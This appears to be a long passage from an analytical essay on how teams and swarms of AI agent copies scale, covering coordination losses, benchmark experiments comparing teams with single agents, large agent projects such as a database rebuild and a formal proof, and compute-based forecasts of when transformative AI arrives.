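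Copies of a model may need rules and enforcement to cooperate, as people do, even though their weights are identical. They have no promotions to compete for and no reason to hoard information, which could remove much of the office politics that slows human organisations. But when Zarov and colleagues trained copies of their model with rewards for teams as a whole, cooperation still declined in a stag hunt, a game in which each player either takes a small, certain prize or tries for a larger one that pays out only if enough others try too. The share trying for the larger prize fell from 98% to 56% over the course of training, and the copies increasingly wrote in their reasoning about the risk that others would not join in. In another game, players could contribute to a common fund. Contributions ended at about half of what players had, but stayed at 94% to 97% when players could punish those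 who gave little.

Shared learning is potentially the biggest difference between AI copies and human workers. A surgeon's skill is lost when the surgeon dies, but copies with the same weights can pool their experience directly, for example by averaging the weight changes from each copy's training. If one copy finds that an experiment fails, the others shouldn't have to repeat it, and the whole group could improve faster than any human profession. For now, copies share learning mostly through notes and the training of later models, because developers usually leave a model's weights fixed once it is in use. Shared learning also spreads mistakes, which can make the copies' errors more correlated.

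These advantages mainly reduce losses from communication and duplicated work, which are probably the largest losses in human organisations. None of them shortens a clinical trial, and only added variety or an outside check, such as a test or an experiment, substantially reduces correlated errors.

### Speed, total work and difficulty

The formulas give very different values for 1,000 copies, partly because they measure different things:

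| Source of loss | Assumption | What 1,000 copies achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in order | 95% of the job is divisible | One job, 19.6 times as fast |
| Communication | A tree, with 1% of an agent's time per channel | The working hours of 980 |
| Duplication | λ between 0.5 and 0.7 | The research of 32 to 126 |
| Correlated error | A correlation of 0.9 | The information in 1.1 independent votes |

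An operator who wants one job done quickly can afford a lot of waste. Zarov and colleagues extend Amdahl's law to show this. Let $w$ be the share of time that agents spend working instead of communicating, $u$ the share of the divided work that turns out to be useful, and $d$ the time the team spends waiting for coordination, as a fraction of the time one agent would need for the whole job. The team's time, compared with one agent's, is then

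$$(1-f) + \frac{f}{n\,w\,u} + d.$$

If 1,000 copies work on a job that is 95% divisible, with $w$ at 98%, they would ideally finish it 19.6 times as fast as one agent. If half of the divided work is useless but there is no waiting, they are still 19.3 times as fast. Adding waiting equal to 2% of the original time lowers the speedup to 13.9-fold.

For total work, waste matters more than waiting if a waiting copy can switch to another job, because a copy that duplicates another's work could have been doing something else. An operator with plenty of jobs can avoid most of the time lost to communication by keeping teams small. If each copy spends 1% of its time on each channel, 1,000 copies in fully connected groups of 50 do the work of 510, but in groups of ten they do the work of 910. Much of the economy consists of jobs that one worker or a small team can do, so these losses may not greatly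 delay a civilization-level threshold such as faster growth. They matter more if growth depends on research.

Teams can also be faster without doing better work. On 12 benchmarks, the eight-specialist teams in Avalon-M1 got about the same average score as a single agent that wrote the same number of tokens, but took about a third of the time.

It is much less clear whether more copies can solve harder problems. They can if the problem splits into parts that each copy can manage, or if a correct answer is easy to recognise, which makes many attempts worthwhile. Mathematical proofs often meet both conditions. Zarov and colleagues report that OpenAI's final proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came from a group of around 10,000 agents running at once. This is good evidence that a large group of agents can solve a very hard problem, but we don't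 know whether a hundred agents with more time would have solved it too.

Human groups can outperform their best member partly because their members know different things. Copies of one model have the same training and usually differ only in their instructions and what they have read since. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far such a group can outperform its members working separately.

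## What experiments with teams of agents show

A team of AI agents usually uses more computing power than one agent on the same task, so a higher score for the team may only reflect the extra computing power. The most informative experiments with small teams give the team and the single agent the same amount. For teams of hundreds or thousands of agents, most of the evidence comes from companies' descriptions of their own projects, which don't include this comparison.

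### Small teams on equal budgets

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and compared a single agent with four kinds of small team. Members of an *independent* team worked separately, and a final step joined their answers without checking them. A *centralized* team had a coordinator that handed out work and checked the results. Members of a *decentralized* team debated until they agreed. A *hybrid* team had a coordinator and some discussion among members.

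| Benchmark | Type of work | One agent's success rate | Relative change with a team, worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Entry-level financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Workbench | Common office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Running a computer by typed commands | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
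| PlanCraft | Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

Centralized teams raised the success rate on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, an increase of 81%. But across all benchmarks and team structures, teams did 0.3% worse on average than one agent.

Records of the runs show why the results differ so much. In financial analysis, one agent could follow regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and a coordinator then combined their findings. A single agent searched for one thing at a time and covered too little of the material. PlanCraft tasks are short chains of steps. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall in three turns. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already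 see the inventory. Messages between the agents used up tokens they needed for thinking.

Larger teams also take many more turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. For a team of $n$ agents, Kim and colleagues fitted the formula

$$\text{turns} = 2.72 \times (n + 0.5)^{1.724},$$

so doubling a large team more than triples its turns. If the budget is fixed, each turn has to get shorter. The average budget was 4,800 tokens, and a single agent took 7.2 turns, which left 667 tokens for each. By the formula, a team of four takes about 36 turns of 130 tokens. A team of ten takes 157 turns of about 31 tokens, enough for a sentence or two.

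Kim and colleagues conclude that on a fixed token budget, agents have too few tokens to reason with once a team grows beyond three or four. The evidence for that exact limit is weak. They fitted the formula to averages for each team structure, and the number of turns varied greatly between structures. Teams of three took 11 turns when the members worked separately and 26 when they debated. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, one older Google model did best with seven. The budget was also very small, since GPT-5 typically uses at least 20 times as many tokens on an hour-long software task. With 100 times the budget, a team of ten would have about 3,000 tokens for each turn.

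The budgets may also have been unequal. Centralized teams succeeded about as often as single agents, but had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens. They must therefore have used about three times as many tokens, perhaps because messages between agents didn't count towards the budget. If so, the comparison favoured the teams, and they still did no better on average.

A second formula predicts success rates from the model's ability, the task and measurements of how the team coordinated. On combinations that Kim and colleagues had not used to fit it, the formula explained 37% of the variation. A version that used only the model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents explained 36%, so the measurements of coordination added very little. The full formula was better at choosing between structures, and picked the best one for 87% of these combinations, compared with 20% for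 random guessing.

Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Most of the table fits this rule. The exception is office work, where decentralized teams gained 6% although a single agent already succeeded 63% of the time. With only six benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether the rule holds generally or fits these results by coincidence.

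### When one agent has everything it needs

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026), a Stanford study, compared single agents with teams of agents under equal limits on the tokens used for thinking. The questions required chaining several facts together, such as finding the birthplace of a certain film's director. The study covered four models and five kinds of team. The table gives average accuracy over all the models and both sets of questions.

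| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% |

Teams clearly beat single agents only at a limit of 100 tokens, which is too few for either to reason usefully. At every higher limit, a single agent was either the best system or statistically tied with the best, and it usually used fewer of its allowed tokens. The gap nearly closed at 10,000 tokens, where coordination did little harm to the teams' results but didn't improve them. The best teams usually used debate, in which two agents answered separately and then criticised each other.

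There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ everything that a single agent can read, and $M$ the messages that members of a team write after reading $C$. Because the messages contain nothing about the answer that wasn't already in $C$,

$$I(Y; C) \geq I(Y; M),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. A perfect reasoner with access to $C$ could always match the team by writing the same messages itself and answering from them.

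Real models reason imperfectly and often overlook things in long or confusing material. Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the text before the model read it. The single agent stayed ahead when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but at 70% a team that worked through the question in steps was clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences did not reverse the order, so a team seems to help more when the useful information is hard to recognise than when there is simply more to read. The inequality also doesn't apply to a team that finds information a single agent never sees, as the financial analysts did. Tran and Kiela did not test that case, because they gave their agents no tools.

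Single agents and teams did not always get the same questions right. On 1,175 of the harder questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 33% correctly as a single agent and 29% as a step-by-step team. At least one of the two was right on 39%. Running both and having a reliable judge choose between their answers could therefore have raised accuracy six percentage points above the single agent's.

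These results may also soon be out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), many teams consist of ordinary models with elaborate instructions, and developers are likely to start training models to cooperate. Kim and colleagues likewise gave every model the same instructions and did not tune them for each team.

### Many agents on one program

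Software is a natural place to try larger teams because agents can write different parts of a program at the same time. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) gave eight web-development jobs to teams of 1 to 32 agents. Teams of about eight used the fewest tokens per agent, and the researchers call this the most efficient size. But total tokens rose with every increase in team size, more slowly than the number of agents up to about eight and faster after that, so a single agent used the fewest tokens overall. The efficiency measure also leaves out the quality of the result.

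The parts then have to fit together. *Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization* (Li, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) gives the example of a shop's program that fails to apply a discount. One agent adds the discount to the pricing code and another adds it to the checkout code. Each change works by itself, but together they apply the discount twice. If each of these changes is worth 2 points by itself and a third agent's repair to the receipt is worth 1, accepting the pricing and receipt changes gains 3 points. Accepting all three changes gains only 1 point, because the double discount is as bad as no discount.

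Li and colleagues prove that if the parts of a program can be sorted into $k$ groups so that no parts in the same group interact, a coordinator can always keep at least $1/k$ of the changes' combined value by accepting the most valuable group of changes. Here the two groups total 5 points, so the coordinator is guaranteed at least 2.5 and gets 3. In a program where every part affects every other, each part needs its own group, and a thousand agents might keep only a thousandth of their work in each round.

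The coding company Cursor met these problems on a much larger scale. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, July 2026) describes an experiment in which swarms, or large groups of agents, rebuilt the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, without access to the original code, the tests or the internet. *Planner* agents divided up the job and *worker* agents wrote the code. Cursor compared an older and a newer way of organising the swarm, using the same models and four hours for each run, and graded the results on millions of database queries with known answers.

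After four hours, the runs with the new method scored between 73% and 85%, and those with the old method between 11% and 77%. The difference was largest when xAI's Grok 4.5 did both jobs. Under the old method, the agents made 68,000 changes in the first two hours, about 70 times as many as under the new one, but most seem to have been wasted. The agents had more than 70,000 merge conflicts, in which two agents change the same code in incompatible ways, and Cursor paused the run before the end of its second hour. Under the new method, they had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours, and the score reached 80%.

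In the old run, 1,173 different agents edited the most contested file, which had 7,771 conflicts, and the planners built three separate versions of the part that handles queries. Cursor's fixes resemble those of a well-run engineering department:

- Planners make the design decisions themselves, and no two of them decide the same question.
- Agents record decisions in shared documents, and a neutral agent settles merge conflicts.
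- When a file gets too big, the system blocks new changes until an agent has split it up.
- Several kinds of reviewer check the work, since each tends to miss different errors.

The new method also produced much shorter programs. With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 planning, swarms using either method eventually passed every test, but the program was 64,305 lines long under the old method and 9,908 under the new one. All the runs under the new method later reached 100%.

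The runs cost between $1,339 and $10,565. The most expensive used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for everything, and its workers alone cost $9,373. In the cheapest, Claude Opus 4.8 did the planning and the workers ran on Composer 2.5, a cheaper model. The workers cost only $411 in total, and planning made up most of the bill. Lin argues that only a few moments in a large project need the best available model. That conclusion suits Cursor, which sells Composer 2.5 and describes Grok 4.5 as its own. Kim and colleagues found the opposite in a test on web research, where strong workers mattered more than a strong coordinator. Both findings could be right, since a detailed plan leaves a programmer with little to decide, while somebody searching the web has to judge each page as it comes up.

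The experiment is good evidence that organisation matters, because the models and the time limit were the same in each pair of runs. Cursor reports no score for an agent working alone, so the results don't show whether a swarm beats a single agent. Lin suspects that most of the benefit comes from giving each agent a small, clear job, and that working in parallel matters less. A single agent has to keep track of both the overall design and the current line of code, and tends to lose one of them. This fits the Stanford result, in which teams did better when a single agent could no longer make good use of what it had read.

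### A thousand agents and one theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995 in a 129-page paper. *Formalizing* such a proof means rewriting it in a language like Lean so that a computer can check every step. Anthropic published the first complete formalization in September 2026. A researcher and dozens of agents produced its 13 million lines in 11 days, using about 6 billion output tokens.

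*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that repeated the project in November in 28.7 hours. The team used about 2 billion output tokens, a third as many as the first project, and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. No researcher directed the work this time, and the agents did not use the special software that had kept track of the first project.

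One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. Anthropic told the lead to divide up the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to ask the lead when a task was unclear. The agents worked out the rest themselves. They used a common database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work, and they submitted each proof to a shared collection, where a program checked it. Automatic messages reminded the lead 19 times how much time was left.

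Each agent also needed its own small virtual computer. In an earlier attempt to run 100 agents on one shared machine, Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Estimates of how many copies of an AI the world's chips can run usually leave out this kind of equipment.

The November team was about nine times as fast as the September one, but the number of agents was only one of several differences. The November team used a newer model, and Anthropic gave it a list of 60 statements to prove, leading up to the theorem, along with 47 smaller results that the earlier team had already proved. If only the number of agents had changed, token use would probably have gone up.

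The task also suited a large team unusually well, because a proof can be split into statements that agents prove separately, and a computer can immediately check whether each proof is right. An agent can build on another agent's work without having to trust or understand it. Even so, Anthropic's early attempts at the first formalization failed because the agents lost track of what others had done.

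### What ten times as many agents are worth

Ord quantified the trade-off between time and tokens in a September 2026 essay, *Swarm Scaling*. Clark (2026) summarizes the main results in *Import AI 475*, a newsletter on AI research. A swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens as a single agent to perform equally well. Each member therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, and because the four worked at the same time, the swarm could in theory finish in about half the time. Using ten times as many agents improved performance about as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens.

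These figures imply a value for λ, the parallelization exponent. If $n$ agents with $t$ tokens each do as well as one agent with $t \times n^{\lambda}$ tokens, then for ten agents

$$10^{\lambda} = 3 \text{ to } 5, \qquad \lambda = \log_{10} 3 \text{ to } \log_{10} 5 \approx 0.48 \text{ to } 0.70.$$

The swarm of four gives a similar answer. Its members had half as many tokens each, so $4^{\lambda}$ must equal 2, and λ is 0.5. In general, a swarm of $n$ finishes $n^{\lambda}$ times as fast as one agent and uses $n^{1-\lambda}$ times as many tokens:

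| Agents | Speed if λ = 0.5 | Tokens if λ = 0.5 | Speed if λ = 0.7 | Tokens if λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 times | 2 times | 2.6 times | 1.5 times |
| 10 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 5 times | 2 times |
| 1,000 | 32 times | 32 times | 126 times | 7.9 times |

Clark's summary doesn't name the models or tasks behind the estimate, so it is hard to say how widely it applies. The averages from Kim and colleagues suggest a much lower λ. Their centralized teams seem to have needed about three times as many tokens as one agent to succeed equally often. If those teams had four members, $4^{1-\lambda}$ is about 3.1 and λ is about 0.2. That average includes tasks poorly suited to teams, such as crafting a wall. Probably no single λ fits all work, and a value that fits four agents may not hold for a thousand.

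The token columns matter as much as the speed columns to a forecaster counting copies. If a company can run a million copies, has plenty of separate jobs for them, and puts them in groups of four, then with λ at 0.5 each job takes half as long but uses twice as many tokens. The company therefore finishes half as many jobs in a year as it would with each copy working alone. In groups of 1,000 it would finish about 3% as many. Ord had hoped λ would be lower, because a high value makes it easier for AI to speed up AI research.

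### The case against swarms

The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical about large numbers of agents. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) accepts that agents working in parallel are faster, but argues that they add much less to intelligence, which he defines as the ability to solve harder problems. In the experiments he reviewed, the gains on harder problems shrank very quickly as agents were added, and may stop altogether. Studies that predict an explosive rise in AI's abilities assume far larger gains, and when he extrapolates both to a billion agents, they differ by several orders of magnitude. Naam finds it hard to imagine even billions of copies of today's models making repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. He also notes that there is less data than he would like, and that better ways of dividing up problems could change this conclusion.

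The small-team experiments mostly support him. At equal budgets, teams did no better on average than one agent, and the Avalon-M1 teams were faster but also no better. The exception is financial analysis, where teams got many more answers right. But those teams may have used more tokens, and the work was ordinary analysis, far from a conceptual breakthrough.

*Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) offers a way to think about why speed and difficulty diverge. Chai simulates research as a network of steps, each of which can start only when the steps it builds on are finished. Chai scores each run by *coverage*, the share of steps the agents have finished, and by *best score*, the value of the best result so far. Chai matched the simulation to two real projects in which AI agents searched for better ways to train a language model and an image generator.

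A typical simulated project has 723 steps in 17 layers, and steps in the last layer take ten times as long as those in the first. One agent would need roughly 3,000 units of time to finish everything, while the longest chain of steps takes about 94, so even unlimited agents could finish only about 30 times as fast. The best results also came late in the two real projects, at 94% and 92% of the way down the network. Near the start of a simulated project, about five changes in six improve on what came before, but in the last layer only about one in three does. Extra agents can try more variations in each layer, but they can't skip the earlier layers to reach the later ones.

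Naam's comparison over a billion agents is less convincing, because part of the gap may come from how he measures the gains. Suppose a model's score on a hard test rises by five points each time it gets ten times as many tokens. With λ at 0.5, ten times as many agents add 2.5 points, and a billion agents add only 22.5. On a chart of test scores, returns would appear to diminish severely. Yet the same billion agents would be worth about 32,000 times one agent's tokens, which is the kind of quantity that models of research growth use. Ord's estimate and Naam's pessimism could therefore both fit the same data. Ord and Naam would still disagree about whether scientific progress is more like a test score or an amount of work.

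The results of the two Cursor methods are another reason to be cautious about extrapolating. With the same models and the same time, one organised swarm scored 80% and one disorganised swarm collapsed. A curve measured on the old method would have been very little help in predicting how the new one performed. Methods for running thousands of agents are at most a year or two old, so today's curves partly reflect inexperience.

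The best evidence against Naam is the Navier–Stokes proof by OpenAI's group of around 10,000 agents. People had failed to solve that problem for decades, so such a group has been involved in at least one result of the kind he doubts. Naam could reply that one success doesn't show that a series will follow, and that the strength of the underlying model may have mattered more than the number of agents.

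### Which tasks gained

Teams helped most on tasks where agents could gather different information at the same time, as in financial analysis, or where a computer could quickly check each piece of work. Formal proofs are the clearest example of work that can be checked this way, and software with good tests comes close. Teams reduced performance most on short tasks where each step depended on the one before. When one agent could take in all the relevant information, a team using the same number of tokens was usually slower or, at best, equally good.

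None of these experiments shows a team doing something that a single agent could not do with any number of tokens. The small-team studies capped the budget at a few thousand tokens, and the large projects had no single agent to compare with. Such a comparison would be slow but possible. If λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 and still holds for 1,000 agents, one agent would have needed between 38 days and five months to match the 28.7-hour proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but far fewer tokens in total. If it finished, that would show that the team's advantage was speed. If it stopped making progress after a few weeks, even with tokens left, that would be the first good evidence that a group of copies can do something one copy can't.

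## Where compute-based forecasts place the threshold

Compute-based forecasters estimate how much computation a certain kind of AI needs, then work out when people will be able to afford it. Most chose their thresholds before anyone had measured how well AI agents work together. In 1988, for example, the roboticist Hans Moravec used an estimate of the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI by 2010 on supercomputers and by 2030 on personal computers, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Both dates are for equally capable software, so the 20-year gap is roughly the time needed to go from a few copies in laboratories to widespread use on personal computers. Most later models give only one date, so readers have to infer how many copies the forecast is for.

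### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 forecast has a civilization-level growth target, but its calculation is about a single model. Cotra's main example of such a model was a "virtual professional", which could do almost any job that a skilled person can do remotely, at about the same cost or less. The forecast estimates the compute needed to train one such model, then the year when somebody could pay for that compute.

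Nobody knew how much training compute that would be, so Cotra used biology to suggest a range:

- *A human lifetime.* By Carlsmith's estimate, the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Over 30 years of growing up, that comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised the figure by a few orders of magnitude because machines learn less efficiently than children.
- *Evolution.* All the nervous systems that natural selection went through on the way to humans performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP.
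- *A neural network of about the brain's size.* Trends in machine learning indicate how many examples a network of that size needs.
- *The genome.* This is similar, but the network has about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

Cotra gave 65% of the weight to the brain-sized network. For that anchor,

$$\text{training compute} = F \times H \times D,$$

where $F$ is the computation the model performs per second of experience, $D$ is the number of examples, and $H$ is the *horizon*, the seconds of experience needed to find out whether an attempt was any good. Predicting a word takes about a second, while running a business might take months. If $F$ is 10¹⁶ and the model needs 10¹⁴ examples, a horizon of one second requires 10³⁰ FLOP, and a horizon of about a day requires 10³⁵. Across all the anchors, the median was around 10³⁵ FLOP with the algorithms of 2020.

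A rough calculation with inputs close to Cotra's shows why the forecast came out around 2050. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. If the price halves every two and a half years, a dollar buys about 4,000 times as much in 2050. If the largest project spends 1% of American output, or some $500 billion, it can afford

$$10^{17} \times 4{,}000 \times 5 \times 10^{11} = 2 \times 10^{32}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

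That is still far short of 10³⁵. But if better algorithms halve the requirement every three years, it falls to about 10³² by 2050, an amount the project can afford.

The number of copies appears nowhere in this calculation. Cotra assumed that people could run the model widely once it existed, and with these inputs the assumption is safe. Suppose the 10³² FLOP run takes 100 days and each copy uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. The training chips can then run

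$$\frac{10^{32}}{8.64 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \times 10^{16}} \approx 1.2\ \text{billion copies}.$$

Each copy would cost about nine cents an hour to run, compared with $360 an hour at 2020 prices, which is more than most professionals charge. A forecast for 2027 has to include running costs, but one for 2050 can omit them because chips will have had 30 years to get cheaper.

Whether the assumption holds also depends on which anchor is right. If a model could learn as efficiently as a child, training it in 100 days would mean giving it 30 years of experience about 110 times as fast as a child gets it. The same chips could then run only about 110 copies at normal speed. So the anchor that implies the earliest date also implies the fewest copies, and growth would reach Cotra's target years after the model was trained.

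In 2022 Cotra gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040, with 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050, as Convergence Analysis reports. Two years earlier, Cotra's own view had been close to the model's. Part of the ten-year change in Cotra's forecast came from lowering the threshold. Cotra was now picturing AI that could automate AI research, and expected everything else to follow fairly soon.

The best-known critic of the method, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued that we can learn very little from the brain's computation about what a machine with a different design would need. The AI Futures Project views the method more favorably. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used the brain's computing power to predict AGI in the late 2020s, which looks much better now than most predictions of that time. But Moravec had changed his own date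 to 2040 by 1999, so the method has never given one clear answer. The AI Futures Project now prefers to extrapolate AI's performance on tests, which were not good enough for this in 2020.

### Text that passes for human

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed a way to estimate training compute without using the brain as a reference. Their *Direct Approach* estimates how much compute it takes to train a model to write text of a given length that a judge can't tell from a person's. If a model can write whole scientific papers that pass for a scientist's, it can presumably do much of the scientist's work.

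A language model in training predicts the next token, and its *loss* measures how bad the predictions are. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because human writing is never fully predictable. The rest, δ, measures how much the model's writing differs statistically from human writing. It is also the average evidence that each token gives an ideal judge about who wrote the text. To reach odds of 10 to 1, the judge needs about

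$$K = \frac{\ln 10}{\delta}\ \text{tokens}.$$

If δ is 0.01, that is 230 tokens, or a long paragraph. A human judge misses most of the evidence, and one who notices a twentieth of it would need 4,600 tokens, about the length of a short scientific paper.

Scaling laws connect δ to training compute. By the law that DeepMind published in 2022 with its Chinchilla model, reaching 0.01 takes about 6 × 10³² FLOP, and the requirement rises steeply with the length of the text:

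$$\text{training compute} \propto K^{6.5}.$$

Producing text that passes for human takes about 90 times as much compute when the text is twice as long, and about 3 million times as much when it is ten times as long. *Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If it grows tenfold a year, changing the target from a paper to a short book ten times as long delays the forecast date by six and a half years. Both dates assume the same technological progress, and both targets are for a single system.

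Barnett and Besiroglu treated the result as a rough upper limit, since an AI could be very useful before its papers were indistinguishable from a scientist's. That limit is doubtful because published papers leave out most of the failed experiments and abandoned drafts, so a model could learn to imitate papers without learning to do the research. The estimate also depends on the scaling law holding far beyond the range in which anyone has tested it. Convergence Analysis notes that both this method and Cotra's assume that more compute will keep improving performance.

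The Direct Approach leaves out inference. It doesn't account for models that generate reasoning for an hour before writing an answer, as the best systems now do, or for how many copies could run at once. The number of copies can still be estimated. A model trained on the Chinchilla recipe with 6 × 10³² FLOP would have about 370 trillion parameters. If training took 100 days, the same chips could then produce around 90 billion tokens a second, enough for 11 billion copies at the speed of human thought. As with Cotra's median, the training run is so large that there would be many copies from the first day.

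Epoch AI's version of the model gave a median date of about 2033. Epoch's later economic model, GATE, gives 2034 for AGI with median settings, though it takes its training requirement from biological anchors.

### From 20% to 100% of tasks

Davidson's 2023 takeoff model describes a transition between two thresholds instead of a single threshold. The transition starts when AI can readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by economic value, and ends when AI can do all of them. "Readily" means that a business could profitably switch to AI within about a year.

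In Davidson's central settings, AI requires 10³⁶ FLOP of effective compute to perform 100% of tasks and 10³² to perform 20%, measured with the algorithms of the early 2020s. The ratio between them, 10,000, is the *effective-compute gap*. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, AI crosses this gap in four years. A gap of 100 would take two years, and a gap of 100 million would take eight. A small gap is plausible if human skills mostly depend on one general ability that AI acquires all at once, and a large one if some tasks need rare data or take months to show whether an attempt worked.

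Growth doesn't stay constant in the model, because AI also does some of the research that makes AI better. The calculation goes round in a loop:

1. Effective training compute determines which tasks AI can do.
2. The compute available for running AI determines how much work it does on those tasks.
3. That work, together with human researchers and the compute for experiments, produces better chips and algorithms.
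4. Better chips and algorithms raise effective compute, which lets AI do more tasks.

Davidson's best guess was that AI would go from 20% to 100% in about three years.

Inference therefore has a real job in this model, unlike in the other two. Davidson gave an example in which training AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP and each copy runs on 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. If training uses a tenth of the year's compute, and AIs doing software research get another tenth, the number of those AIs is

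$$\frac{10^{36}}{3.15 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \times 10^{16}} \approx 3\ \text{trillion}.$$

It is hard to imagine a use for 3 trillion programmers. Davidson concluded that developers could train a smaller or less able model and compensate with more inference per task, which would bring AGI forward significantly. Ord's rule of thumb is that ten times the inference is worth about five times the pre-training. By that rule, if each AI uses 1,000 times as much inference, training can be about 125 times smaller. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the system arrives about two years earlier, and there is still enough compute for 3 billion copies. The rule may not hold over such a large range, but a forecaster who expects a large surplus of copies should still expect the individual-level threshold sooner.

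The model also includes a penalty for working in parallel. Davidson's central value for the parallelization exponent, λ, was 0.7, based on human research. At that value, 3 billion researchers would count as about 4 million.

With Davidson's own settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson assumed. With updated figures, the median falls in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project. Both versions use the same threshold, so the earlier date reflects a change in the forecast rather than in the definition.

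### The superhuman coder

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, depends on a much narrower milestone, the *superhuman coder*. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as an AI system of which an AI company could run 30 agents for every human research engineer it has, using 5% of its compute budget. Each agent must on average complete coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, in any researcher's area of expertise. The definition excludes deciding which experiments to run.

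This definition specifies the agents' quality, number, speed and share of compute. For a company with 500 engineers, it requires 15,000 agents that each work 30 times as fast as the best engineer, equivalent to 450,000 such engineers. If the company had as many chips as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, 5% of its compute would be about 87,000 H100-equivalents, or about six per agent.

Six chips might be enough to run one superhuman coder, which has two minutes to do a task that takes a person an hour. At GPT-5's token use on METR's tasks, it would need 830 to 8,300 tokens a second, and six chips produce about 2,700 at the output Epoch AI estimated for GPT-5. The speed of a single copy is a harder problem, because a model writes its tokens one after another. At the 50 tokens a second that Zarov and colleagues assumed for their agents, a copy writes only 6,000 tokens in two minutes. The company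 would need faster chips or a model that uses far fewer tokens per task. Otherwise each "agent" would have to be a team of copies, which would bring back coordination costs.

The definition hardly covers coordination, because it measures how quickly agents finish their own tasks, not what 15,000 of them achieve together. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, forecasters from the company FutureSearch pointed out that even a single project needs somebody to choose an approach, divide the work among the agents and combine their results. The forecasters were more cautious than Lifland and Jurkovic about almost every step.

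One of Lifland and Jurkovic's two methods extrapolates METR's time horizon. In early 2025, the best model could do, with 80% reliability, tasks that take people 15 minutes, and the two forecasters estimated that this length was doubling every four and a half months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of a month and a half of working time, which is ten doublings away. Lifland thought it would need ten years of working time, or about 16 doublings. At a constant pace, reaching Jurkovic's level takes 45 months and reaching Lifland's takes 73. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, which both considered quite likely, those times fall to 29 and 37 months, so their very large disagreement about the ability required changes the date by only eight months.

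The other method starts when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench and adds up what is still missing. The table gives median estimates in months of progress at the 2024 pace:

| What is still missing | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Working in large, complex programs | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
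| Managing several linked projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Before the cost-and-speed step, the AI already does the company's own coding projects at the same cost and speed as a person, so the step adds only more copies and faster work. It makes up about a sixth of the total in each column, which means these forecasters thought developing the abilities would take much longer than adding copies and speed. They were far from certain, and Lifland's 80% interval for the step runs from one month to four years.

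### New models and new milestones

In April 2025, Lifland's all-things-considered median date for the superhuman coder was 2030, Jurkovic's was 2028 and FutureSearch's was 2033. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 was their most likely year, not their median.

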